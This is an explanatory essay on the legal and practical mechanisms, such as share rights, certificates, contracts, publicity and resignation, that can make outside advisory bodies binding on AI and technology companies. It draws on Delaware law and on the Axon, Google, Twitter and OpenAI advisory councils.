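# Mechanisms that make outside advisory bodies binding on AI developers

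## What makes outside advice binding on a company

AI companies often seek outside advice on safety, ethics or the effects of their products. An *outside body* is a group that advises, judges or oversees a company and whose members are neither its employees nor its executives. Most outside bodies can only advise. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a council of researchers in fields such as psychology and psychiatry to advise it on users' well-being. Some of its members had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first. But in the announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and it can launch a product even if the council objects.

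A few companies have given outsiders more than an advisory role. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a post stays on Facebook or Instagram. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a trust the power to elect directors. In medical research, regulators back the authority of the ethics boards that review studies on people. All of these arrangements are called "binding", but the word means something different in each, and explaining the differences requires a little company law.

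### Who decides inside a company

A company's shareholders elect its directors, who together form the board and choose the executives who run the business. In the United States each state has its own company law, and the rules below are Delaware's because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's affairs or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Shareholders also approve certain major transactions, but even they have no right to manage the business day to day, as the corporate law text on Open Casebook explains. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders (*The Delaware Way*, the state's guide), but not to an adviser.

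An outside body starts with no authority over a company. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives directors a reason to listen to one, because it protects a director who relies in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, but it doesn't penalize directors who ignore advice. The board also can't give an outside council the board's powers by making it a board committee, because section 141(c) allows only directors to sit on those committees.

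Real authority has to come from a legal document. The most powerful one is the *certificate of incorporation*, the founding document that a company files with the state, which sets out the company's classes of shares, among other things. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a class can carry full, limited or no voting power, along with special rights. For example, the certificate can let the holders of one class elect one or more directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The legal power to elect and remove some or all of a company's directors is called an *appointment right*. A single special share could in principle give its holder control of a majority of the board.

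An outside body might also gain power through the company's certificate of incorporation without owning shares. Section 102(d), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, allows most provisions of a certificate to depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body". Under that wording, a certificate could bar the company from taking a specified action until a named council made a specified finding.

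A *trust*, as the IRS, the US tax agency, defines it, is a relationship in which one person holds property but must keep or use it for the benefit of another. Trustees can hold shares, including a share with an appointment right. Delaware also permits trusts that serve a purpose and have no beneficiary. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a person whom the trust's terms appoint can enforce such a trust. This matters because, without a beneficiary, few other people may have standing to complain if the trustees do nothing.

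A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This gives directors room to accept advice that costs money. In July 2026 a Delaware judge held for the first time that a court could not judge a PBC's directors by whether they got the best price when control of the company changed hands. The law firm Cooley summarises the ruling in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

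A company that is free to accept outside advice is not necessarily obliged to take it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the balancing duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a listed company worth $100 billion, where 2% would be $2 billion, the $2 million threshold applies, and many investors could meet it. An advisory council with no shares could not sue.

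The law is less settled on contracts between the company and the council. Section 141(a) gives management to the board, and a contract that hands the board's judgment to someone else may conflict with it. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and its founder on this ground. The state's Supreme Court reversed him in January 2026 without reaching the merits, only because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the signing (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026).

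Meanwhile the legislature had changed the statute. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now lets a company agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take certain actions without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". A council that owns no shares and plans to own none cannot make such a contract with the company, but an investor might sign one that names the council as the body whose consent is needed. The wording seems to permit this, since its list of possible persons and bodies is open-ended.

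### Three senses of "binding"

Advice is *legally binding* if disregarding it breaches a duty that someone can enforce, or if the company's contrary act is void because the company lacked the power to do it. For example, if only one class of shares can elect a certain director, a vote by the other shareholders fills no seat. In ordinary business, however, section 124 of Delaware's corporation law says an act is not invalid merely because the company had no power to do it. A shareholder can ask a court to forbid the act, the company can sue the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can go to court, but the section gives advisers no similar right.

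Advice is *procedurally binding* if the company must consult the body or answer it publicly but may then decide for itself. Advice is *practically binding* if the company may ignore it but expects to lose more than it gains by doing so. For example, staff might quit, customers might leave, or a regulator might start to scrutinize the company.

These all differ from influence, which is the degree to which the body changes what the company does, and from independence. A body is independent to the extent that the company cannot choose, reward or replace its members based on their conclusions. A university professor who criticises a company in the press may be completely independent of it but have no power to bind it. If a founder's old friend holds a special share with a veto, that power is legally binding even though the friend has very little independence.

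Three invented cases show where the lines fall.

Suppose a chatbot company has accepted all forty recommendations its advisory council made over three years. This record shows compliance and perhaps influence, but the executives may have agreed with the council, or the council may have learned to recommend only what the company already planned to do. To call the advice binding, even in the practical sense, one would need a case in which the company wanted to refuse but complied because of the consequences of refusing.

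Now suppose a second company announces on its website that it will not sell any model that its safety council vetoes. There is no contract, the certificate does not mention the council, and the council owns no shares. If the company then releases a vetoed model, the council has no legal grounds to sue. A customer or regulator might object that the announcement was misleading, but that is a different complaint and leaves the model on sale. Legally, the veto was only advice. It may still bind in practice if enough employees or customers would leave over a broken promise, which can't be judged from the wording of the promise alone.

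A third company signs a contract with its council that requires it to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within sixty days. The recommendations are only procedurally binding, since the company can refuse every one of them, but the duty to reply is legally binding because the council can sue for breach if the company stays silent. One arrangement can therefore bind in two senses at once, so it helps to establish exactly what the company has to do before asking how firmly it has to do it.

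### The five questions

The same five questions can be put to any of these arrangements:

1. Which decisions does the power cover?
2. What sets it off?
3. What follows if the company disregards the body?
4. Who can enforce that consequence?
5. Who can repeal the arrangement?

The first two questions determine the scope of the power. A council with an absolute veto over "major model releases" may never get to use it if executives decide what counts as major, or if the council can review only what executives choose to submit. The next two determine how much force the power has. A large contractual penalty has little effect if only a council with no money for lawyers can claim it.

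Repeal, the last item in the list, limits the effect of all the others. If the company can cancel the arrangement and then go ahead, it will never face the consequences of disregarding the body, however severe they are. It will face only the consequences of cancelling, which under Delaware law depend heavily on where the body's power is written down.

| Where the power is written | Who can take it away |
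|---|---|
| A published policy or a board resolution | The directors alone |
| A contract | Both parties together, or the company alone if it accepts the cost of breach |
| The bylaws (a company's internal rules) | The shareholders, and also the directors if the certificate lets them |
| The certificate of incorporation | The directors propose, and a majority of the voting shares must approve |
| A clause in the certificate that requires a larger vote | The same larger vote |
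| The special rights of one class of shares | The directors and the voting shares, plus a majority of that class |

The last three rows follow from section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. According to the corporate law text on Open Casebook, a certificate is not a "forever" contract, but the directors and the shareholders must both approve an amendment. The bottom row is the most relevant to an outside body because, if the body is the only holder of its class, the company needs its consent to an amendment that would take away that class's rights.

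A *precommitment* is a step taken now that makes a later change of mind difficult or impossible. The table roughly ranks the documents by how much precommitment each offers, but this also depends on who controls the votes. If one founder sits on the board and holds most of the voting shares, a clause in the certificate may be hardly harder to undo than a blog post.

### What it costs to disregard advice

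A simple model combines these factors for illustration. Its figures are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real outside body. The company gains *G* by disregarding the advice. If it does so openly, it faces a consequence of size *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. It can instead repeal the arrangement first, at a loss of *R*, and then act freely.

The company gains nothing extra by following the advice, *G* − *pL* by openly defying it, and *G* − *R* by repeal. It will disregard the advice, through defiance or repeal, whenever *G* is greater than the smaller of *pL* and *R*.

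Suppose a company's outside body opposes a release that would earn the company $50 million. In the first two rows below, repeal costs $300 million.

| Chance and size of the consequence | Expected loss (*pL*) | Cost of repeal (*R*) | Net result of defiance | Net result of repeal | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $100 million | $10 million | $300 million | +$40 million | −$250 million | Defies the body |
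| 60% of $200 million | $120 million | $300 million | −$70 million | −$250 million | Follows the advice |
| 60% of $200 million | $120 million | $20 million | −$70 million | +$30 million | Repeals, then releases |

The company ignores the advice in the first row and is bound by it in the second. In the third row, the penalty is just as large and as likely as in the second, but the company releases the product anyway because it can avoid the penalty by spending $20 million on repeal. Doubling the penalty to $400 million would not change that decision. The advice would bind only if the cost of repeal rose above $50 million.

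The mechanisms act on different variables. Publicity mainly raises *L*, because the company can lose reputation and staff. A duty to reply raises *p*, because a refusal is harder to hide when the company must publish it. A court order that stops the release removes the gain, *G*. *R* includes lawyers' fees, the delay while shareholders vote, and any embarrassment from publicly abolishing a safety body.

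Among other simplifications, the model treats the company as a single decision-maker with one set of financial interests, but the executive who wants the launch may collect a bonus long before any consequence arrives. The model also assumes that the company estimates *p* correctly. A company that wrongly believes nobody will find out can defy an advisory body even when an accurate estimate would have shown that the advice was worth following.

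### Design choices, and the case for binding power

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out, under five headings, the options a company has when it creates such a board. It focuses on developers of the most advanced AI systems and on boards that might reduce large-scale risks to society.

The board could advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene.

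An internal board consists of employees. It gets information easily, but senior management can disband it at will. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. This makes it more independent and lets it legally bind the company, but it knows less about what happens inside.

*Membership* covers who appoints the first members and their successors, what expertise they need, how much time they give and whether the company pays them. The paper recommends that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and should never be based on the substance of the member's decisions.

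*Decision-making.* If the board needs too large a majority or too many members present to make a decision, it will tend to do nothing. It also cannot react to an emergency if it can meet only at the company's request.

An advisory board needs money, information and access to outside experts. A company that supplies the money and information directly can use them as leverage over the board.

The fourth choice includes whether the board's decisions should be binding. Schuett and colleagues think that an external board can have legally binding powers if both sides agree to them by contract, perhaps with financial penalties. Even then, they say, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. In the model, the penalty sets *L*, and a company with a large enough *G* will pay it and carry on.

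The contract also has to specify whether the company can override the ethics board. One option in the paper is to let the directors do so if they vote by at least as large a majority as the ethics board did. If eight of eleven members had voted to block a release (73%), seven of nine directors (78%) would have to vote to overrule them, since six (67%) would be too few. Each override would apply to only one decision. A company may accept such a clause more readily than an absolute veto, and overruling the ethics board would still require most of the directors to go on record against its decision.

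Schuett and colleagues argue that a board with binding powers is likely to be more effective at reducing risk and makes the company's commitment to safety more credible. However, they expect many companies to refuse such a board because it would undermine the company's own power, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. They based these judgments on reasoning and could not compare binding boards with non-binding ones, because at the time of writing they could point to only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board.

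Demanding binding power may scare companies off, which is a serious concern because a strict standard that no company adopts protects nobody, while an advisory council might at least catch some mistakes. But binding power can be limited. A company that would never hand over its product strategy might accept a veto on a few dangerous kinds of release, or an override clause like the one above. Companies also benefit from being credible, and staff, customers and regulators have reason to discount promises that a company can drop without consequence. Some companies have agreed to more than advice. Anthropic, for example, announced its trust a few months after the paper appeared.

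Another objection is that directors may come to treat safety as somebody else's job if an outside body has the last word on it. Schuett and colleagues raise a narrower version of this concern, that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board's work. This would be especially bad if the board can manage only a quick check. They say the company should make clear what it expects of each team and give the teams the right incentives.

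Under company law, responsibility can move with power, which partly answers the broader objection. When a certificate of incorporation gives some of the board's powers to other people, section 141(a) gives those people the matching duties too. Delaware has a similar rule for close corporations, which have few shareholders and choose to follow special rules. Under section 350, in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), shareholders who take over the directors' discretion by agreement also take on the directors' liability for as long as they control the decisions.

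But liability can fall on the wrong party. An agreement under section 350 may include someone who owns no shares, yet the statute puts the liability on the shareholders who signed and doesn't mention the outsider. An ordinary contract with an ethics board raises the same difficulty, because the ethics board gains a say over the company's decisions and nothing in section 141(a) gives it a director's duties.

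An outside body with a narrow veto can block a release but can never approve one on the directors' behalf. At least on paper, this seems to keep the directors responsible for every release that goes ahead, since they have to satisfy themselves that a model is safe before the question reaches the outside body. A mistaken refusal is harder to deal with. If the body blocks a product that would have done a lot of good, the directors can fairly say that the decision was not theirs, and the body's members may answer to no one.

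## Publicity and resignation as leverage without formal power

An advisory body with no contract, shares or veto can still create problems for a company that ignores its advice. Its members often know about the company's plans before the public does, and the company usually chose them partly for their reputations. They can argue with executives in private, publish their advice, or resign.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called *exit*, or try to change it by complaining, which he called *voice*. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave. But if leaving is easy, the most demanding people tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. In Nigeria, for example, dissatisfied shippers moved their goods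 from the state railway to trucks. The railway could fall back on public money, so the lost revenue did it little harm, and its managers no longer heard from the customers most likely to demand improvements.

Private advice, the mildest form of voice, works by changing what executives believe. They may not have realised that a product could hurt people, or that customers would hate it, and they can change course quietly without admitting a mistake. If they already understand the risk and still want to go ahead, private advice gives them no new reason to stop.

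Publication lets other people put pressure on the company. An advisory body might publish its own reports, or a member might leak its advice to a journalist. But executives who have read their advisers' leaked objections in a newspaper will probably tell the advisers less next time.

Members who resign withdraw their implied approval of the company. If the company has told customers about its ethics board, it has to explain why the board resigned. In the cost model above, resignation, like publicity, raises the expected loss from disregarding advice.

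### What outsiders can learn from a resignation

Most customers and journalists can't judge a company's unreleased technology, but they can see whether the people who studied it have quit. An adviser who resigns gives up access to the company and a chance to influence its later products. Someone with mild doubts would usually stay, so a resignation suggests serious ones. Economists call this a *costly signal*, an action that reveals something hidden because people would rarely find it worthwhile unless the hidden thing were true.

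Bayes' rule shows how far an observer should move. Write *H* for "the project is seriously harmful" and *R* for the resignations. Then

P(*H* | *R*) = P(*R* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*R* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*R* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

Suppose an observer initially gives a project a 20% chance of being seriously harmful, and nine of the twelve members of an ethics board would resign in 30% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such projects, 200 would be harmful, and 60 of those would lead to a mass resignation. So would 16 of the 800 harmless projects. A mass resignation should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance of serious harm from 20% to 60 out of 76, or about 79%.

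An observer learns much less from a single resignation. If one member would quit in 50% of harmful cases and 25% of harmless ones, the estimate rises only to about 33%. The table gives both results and two variations, all with invented numbers.

| What the observer sees | Harmful projects (of 200) | Harmless projects (of 800) | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of twelve members quit | 60 | 16 | 79% |
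| One member quits | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Nine quit, on a board whose members tend to follow one another | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| No mass resignation | 140 | 784 | 15% |

The strength of resignations as evidence of harm depends mostly on how much more likely they are in a harmful case than in a harmless one. Nine departures are fifteen times as likely in a harmful case, while a single departure is only twice as likely. In the third row, the members copy each other or share a political outlook, so a mass resignation happens in 10% of harmless cases. Nine departures are then much weaker evidence than nine independent judgments would be.

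The last row shows why a company might want an ethics board even if it never takes the board's advice. As long as the members stay, an observer who trusts them should worry slightly less than before, so the company benefits without changing anything.

If the public already hates a project, leaving protects an adviser's reputation and may even win praise. The adviser then gives up less by resigning, so observers should treat the resignation as weaker evidence that the project is dangerous. Members may also resign for other reasons, such as the company breaking its word to them. Both complications matter when interpreting the simultaneous resignations of nine Axon advisers.

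### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board was four years old in 2022 and included specialists in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. The members knew they were only advisers. Management could ignore them, as Barrett (2022) noted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*.

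For several years private and published advice seemed to work. In 2019 the board's first report concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025), and Axon kept it off the cameras. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, and it promoted legislation on licence plate readers. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members listed these decisions as evidence of their influence, but added that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

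Axon first raised the idea of an armed drone with the board more than a year before the resignations, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Police would send in the drone when an officer might otherwise have to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. Because Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and it began work on a public report.

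On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was starting to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. Each drone would sit in a ceiling case that looked like a smoke detector until a trained operator took control of it remotely. It could fire at a target up to 40 feet away. Surveillance cameras around the building would stream live video.

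This went far beyond the pilot that the board had opposed. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that the board had never considered using the drone against mass shootings, and that for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, and said the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it. Axon acknowledged that the board had looked at armed drones. Its announcement, which UAS Vision reposted, mentioned the board's earlier review of police drones and a majority vote.

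The board then publicly criticised the plan, but Smith told the Associated Press that he was going ahead with it. On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day Smith announced a pause "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). In a joint statement published on Monday, the nine wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and that they had lost faith in it as a partner.

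Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who left had not voted against it. This suggests that the resignations were about more than armed drones in general. The new plan was much broader than the pilot, and the company had announced it without going through the board.

The duty to consult was meant to be procedurally binding, but it had little force on its own. The table applies the five questions to that duty and to the members' freedom to resign.

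| Question | Axon's duty to consult | The members' freedom to resign |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does it cover? | Those in the board's operating principles, including, by Friedman's account, the drone announcement | Any decision the members find out about |
| What sets it off? | A company plan that falls under the principles | The members' own judgment |
| What follows if the company disregards the body? | In 2022, nothing except the members' reaction | Bad publicity and the loss of the advisers |
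| Who can enforce that consequence? | In practice, only the members, by protesting or leaving | Customers, staff, investors and lawmakers, if they care |
| Who can repeal it? | Axon | Nobody can make the members stay, but Axon can replace them |

### How much of the pause did the resignations cause?

The sequence of events suggests that the resignations mattered. The 8–4 vote, the private pleas and the public criticism had not stopped or reversed the announcement. Smith was still defending the plan a few days before he paused it, and the pause came within hours of the news that most of the board was leaving. Techdirt's *Company That Turned 'Excited Delirium' Into A Thing* (2022), an article that attacked the plan, credited the resignations for the pause in an update.

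But the same article shows why the timing doesn't prove that the resignations caused the pause. Its original criticism was written over the weekend, before the news of either. The announcement had already upset many people outside Axon, and Smith had spent part of the intervening days answering questions about it on Reddit. The "feedback" in his statement could have come from the board, the public or both. Public anger might have forced a pause a few days later even if every board member had stayed.

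In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation, and that the discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues. He regretted that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions. A chief executive has an obvious reason to describe a retreat as listening, so his account is weak evidence of why Axon halted the plans.

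The pause also cost Axon no current sales, and the company could restart the work whenever it liked. In a statement quoted by Government Fleet, Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said that the delivery date he had mentioned, a few years away, was not a launch timeline. Friedman likewise thought Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to sell. A walkout that stopped a profitable product already on the market would be much stronger evidence of leverage.

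The resignations probably led Axon to pause sooner and made it harder for the company to wait for the criticism to die down. It's less clear whether Axon would have paused without them. Their effect also can't be fully separated from that of the outcry, since nine experts resigning gave journalists a new story and other critics better grounds for objecting.

### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The company calls it independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports also seemed to have disappeared from the site.

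In January 2023 the former members published a report that called for accuracy and safety thresholds for Taser drones, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any use of force. Hirschman had described this combination of exit and voice, in which people who still have to live with an organisation's effects may leave it and then fight it from outside.

The resignations stopped Axon's school project for a time, but they didn't persuade the company to abandon armed drones. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads" in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. By September 2023 Axon was still exploring a Taser drone in its research programme, though it had none for sale.

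Some shareholders also objected. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolent responses to conflict, submitted a proposal for Axon to discontinue the drones. It complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice either.

Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras worn by about 50 officers. The system compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and with another 724 with serious outstanding warrants. Officers received no alert when it found a match, because staff would analyse the results later at the station (Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado). The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described the test as a limited trial of whether the technology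 worked.

Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, that accuracy had improved a lot since then, and that the company was now resuming evaluation. Friedman wanted evidence and asked Axon to disclose its tests. As chair of the board, he could have raised this with the company before the trial began, but by 2025 he was commenting from outside. Biometric Update reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner said the trial had gone ahead without her approval, while the police said they didn't need it.

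Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for three years after the walkout. It may still have been following the board's advice, but it may equally have been waiting for better technology. The board's influence on the original 2019 decision is also hard to isolate, because public opposition and concern about racial injustice had pushed several large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police.

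In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, an American drone manufacturer. Resilience Media's *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (2026) reported that Axon will hold a non-voting minority stake and become Skydio's only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The deal supports the companies' Drone as First Responder partnership, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). In such programmes, police send a drone to an emergency ahead of officers. The deal makes Axon a much bigger drone business than it was in 2022, but it doesn't show that Axon has revived the Taser drone.

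### Google's and Twitter's councils

Two other well-known departures gave advisers even less leverage, because the councils themselves soon disappeared.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI ethics. Within days one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had reviewed anything.

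The employees had leverage because Google needed their work and didn't want a long fight with them. But they used it against the council's membership, and no product was at stake. The episode shows that a public dispute can change what a company does, but it provides little evidence about whether advisers can use one to get their advice followed.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council consisted of around a hundred outside groups and experts who advised the company on problems such as harassment and child safety. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three members resigned and said publicly that users' safety was declining. Four days later Twitter dissolved the whole council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

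A small fraction of Twitter's council resigned, and Musk had little reason to fear their departure. He had taken the company private, so worried investors could not sell their shares on a public market, and he was openly hostile to the company's previous approach to moderation. Some advertisers had already stopped buying ads. The members who stayed soon lost their positions too, so keeping quiet would not have preserved the resigning members' access for long.

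### OpenAI's council and adult mode

On 14 October 2025, within hours of OpenAI announcing its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, chief executive Sam Altman said on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Altman hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The plan drew immediate criticism, and Altman answered that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

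OpenAI first planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to early 2026. It briefed the council in January. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the members unanimously opposed the feature, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* recounted that OpenAI had already told the council it intended to proceed despite their concerns, and that it continued the work.

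Some of the council's concerns matched problems inside the company. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would misclassify as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be perfect.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch without a new date, though it said that adult mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gave several causes:

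- Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality.
- The errors in the age checks were a legal risk as well as a danger to children.
- Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside".

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, which made the council's warning about suicide harder to dismiss. According to TechSpot, the company said it was delaying adult mode to concentrate on other products, and it planned long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

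The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, and none of these accounts mentions a member resigning over adult mode. But its advice was not enough in January, when OpenAI heard a unanimous objection and continued with its plans. The March postponement came before the Journal's report, so publicity from the report can't have caused it, though that publicity may have contributed to the decision to shelve the feature a few weeks later.

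The council may still have had some influence. Its warnings could have given worried employees better arguments, or made investors take the reputational risk more seriously. But the technical failures and the poor business case might have stopped the launch without it. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Nobody outside the company can rank these causes with much confidence, and people inside it might disagree.

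### Can a board use resignation more than once?

Resignation is limited as leverage because a board can use it only once. Afterwards the members lose their access to the company's plans, and the company can replace them with people who complain less. For example, the nine members who resigned from Axon's board wrote that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of building, and they gave that up when they left. Axon then created a council headed by an executive and published much less about its work.

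Suppose a board's members expect eight more serious disputes with the company and think they would win one in four. By resigning now they would give up about two future wins, so they should resign only if they expect that to achieve more. If the company has begun to announce products without consulting them, they should lower their estimate of what staying is worth. The Axon members seem to have reached roughly this conclusion. They had stayed when the company rejected their advice before, but they resigned when it didn't ask for their advice.

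Staying also carries risks. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and easily discounted them, while the officials told themselves they were doing some good from inside. A company's advisers can fall into the same role. Their presence reassures outsiders, as in the last row of the Bayesian table, and the company learns that they won't resign when it disappoints them.

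The main reply to the objection is that resignation works best as a threat. If executives believe the board will resign over a certain product, they may drop or change it. The board then keeps its seats and its access, and can make the same threat again.

The claim that a threat to resign gives a board influence is plausible but very hard to test. When a threat succeeds, nobody resigns and the public may never hear about it. Most cases that make the news are ones where the threat failed or nobody made it clearly enough, so a list of resignations will make the threat look weaker than it is. But a board with no influence might also go years without a resignation, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a board whose threats work. Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition could have come from fear of a walkout, but it could just as easily have come from a persuasive report.

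The threat to resign is also hard to make credible. Once the company has launched the product, leaving won't undo the launch and will end whatever influence the members still have. Members who care only about future influence will tend to stay, and executives who expect this will ignore the threat. A threat is more believable when members have other reasons to leave, such as professional reputations that would suffer if they stayed, or an unwillingness to take part. Members can also make backing down embarrassing by stating in advance, preferably in public, what would make them leave. If they say only that the board is "deeply concerned", executives can't tell what would trigger a resignation, and if they threaten to quit over every disagreement, executives will soon stop believing them.

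### When the threat has force

Unity matters because the company can otherwise keep the members who agree with it and present the rest as a faction. The three people who resigned from Twitter's council of about a hundred could not claim to speak for it. The nine of twelve who resigned from Axon's board came much closer to speaking for theirs, even though the board had split 8–4 on the earlier pilot. Members can act together without agreeing on every product. Those who disagree about a particular drone, for example, might still agree to all resign if the company announces one without consulting them.

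Advisers also need to act while the company can still change course easily. Axon could easily pause its drone because it had nothing to sell yet. OpenAI's council gave its view three months after Altman had announced adult mode. By then, backing down meant disappointing users and contradicting the chief executive. A duty to consult is valuable mainly because it gives advisers time to object before the company has committed itself in public, but Axon skipped the consultation when it was in a hurry.

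Outsiders learn more from a resignation when advisers are free to explain it. The Axon members were able to publish a joint statement giving their reasons and describing the vote. If a confidentiality agreement had kept them silent, observers would have struggled to tell whether the nine had resigned in protest or were just too busy to continue. Even without such an agreement, an adviser who depends on the company for income or research funding may stay quiet.

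Finally, the warning has to reach someone who is able and willing to hurt the company. Employees could do so at Google, and investors apparently could at OpenAI. Axon's critics had less leverage because its main customers are police departments, some of which may want the products that the board opposed. Friedman said the board had tried from the start to persuade Axon that its real customer was the community that a police agency serves. Those communities live with the technology but don't buy it, so their anger has little effect on Axon unless they can get their local government to refuse a purchase.

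## Contracts that commit a company in advance

When Axon skipped its duty to consult its ethics board, the members could only protest or leave. A contract can give an outside body more power, because a court can make a company that breaks it pay damages or do what it promised. A contract is also one of the simplest forms of precommitment, because the company signs before it knows which products the body will object to.

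Under American and English law, a promise usually becomes enforceable when the other side gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. Courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair. An adviser who agrees to attend four meetings a year in return for the company's promise to delay a release has probably given consideration, even without a fee, but one who has only accepted an invitation and may stop attending at any time probably has not.

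### From promise to remedy

A company can promise to consult an outside panel, to answer it or to obey it.

| What the company promises | What counts as breach | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|
| To consult the panel before a release | Releasing the product before the panel has given its view | Order the consultation, if the panel sues in time |
| To answer the panel's objections | Missing the deadline, or replying without reasons | Order the company to publish its reasons |
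| To obey the panel | Releasing the product despite an objection | Forbid the release, or award money if it has already happened |

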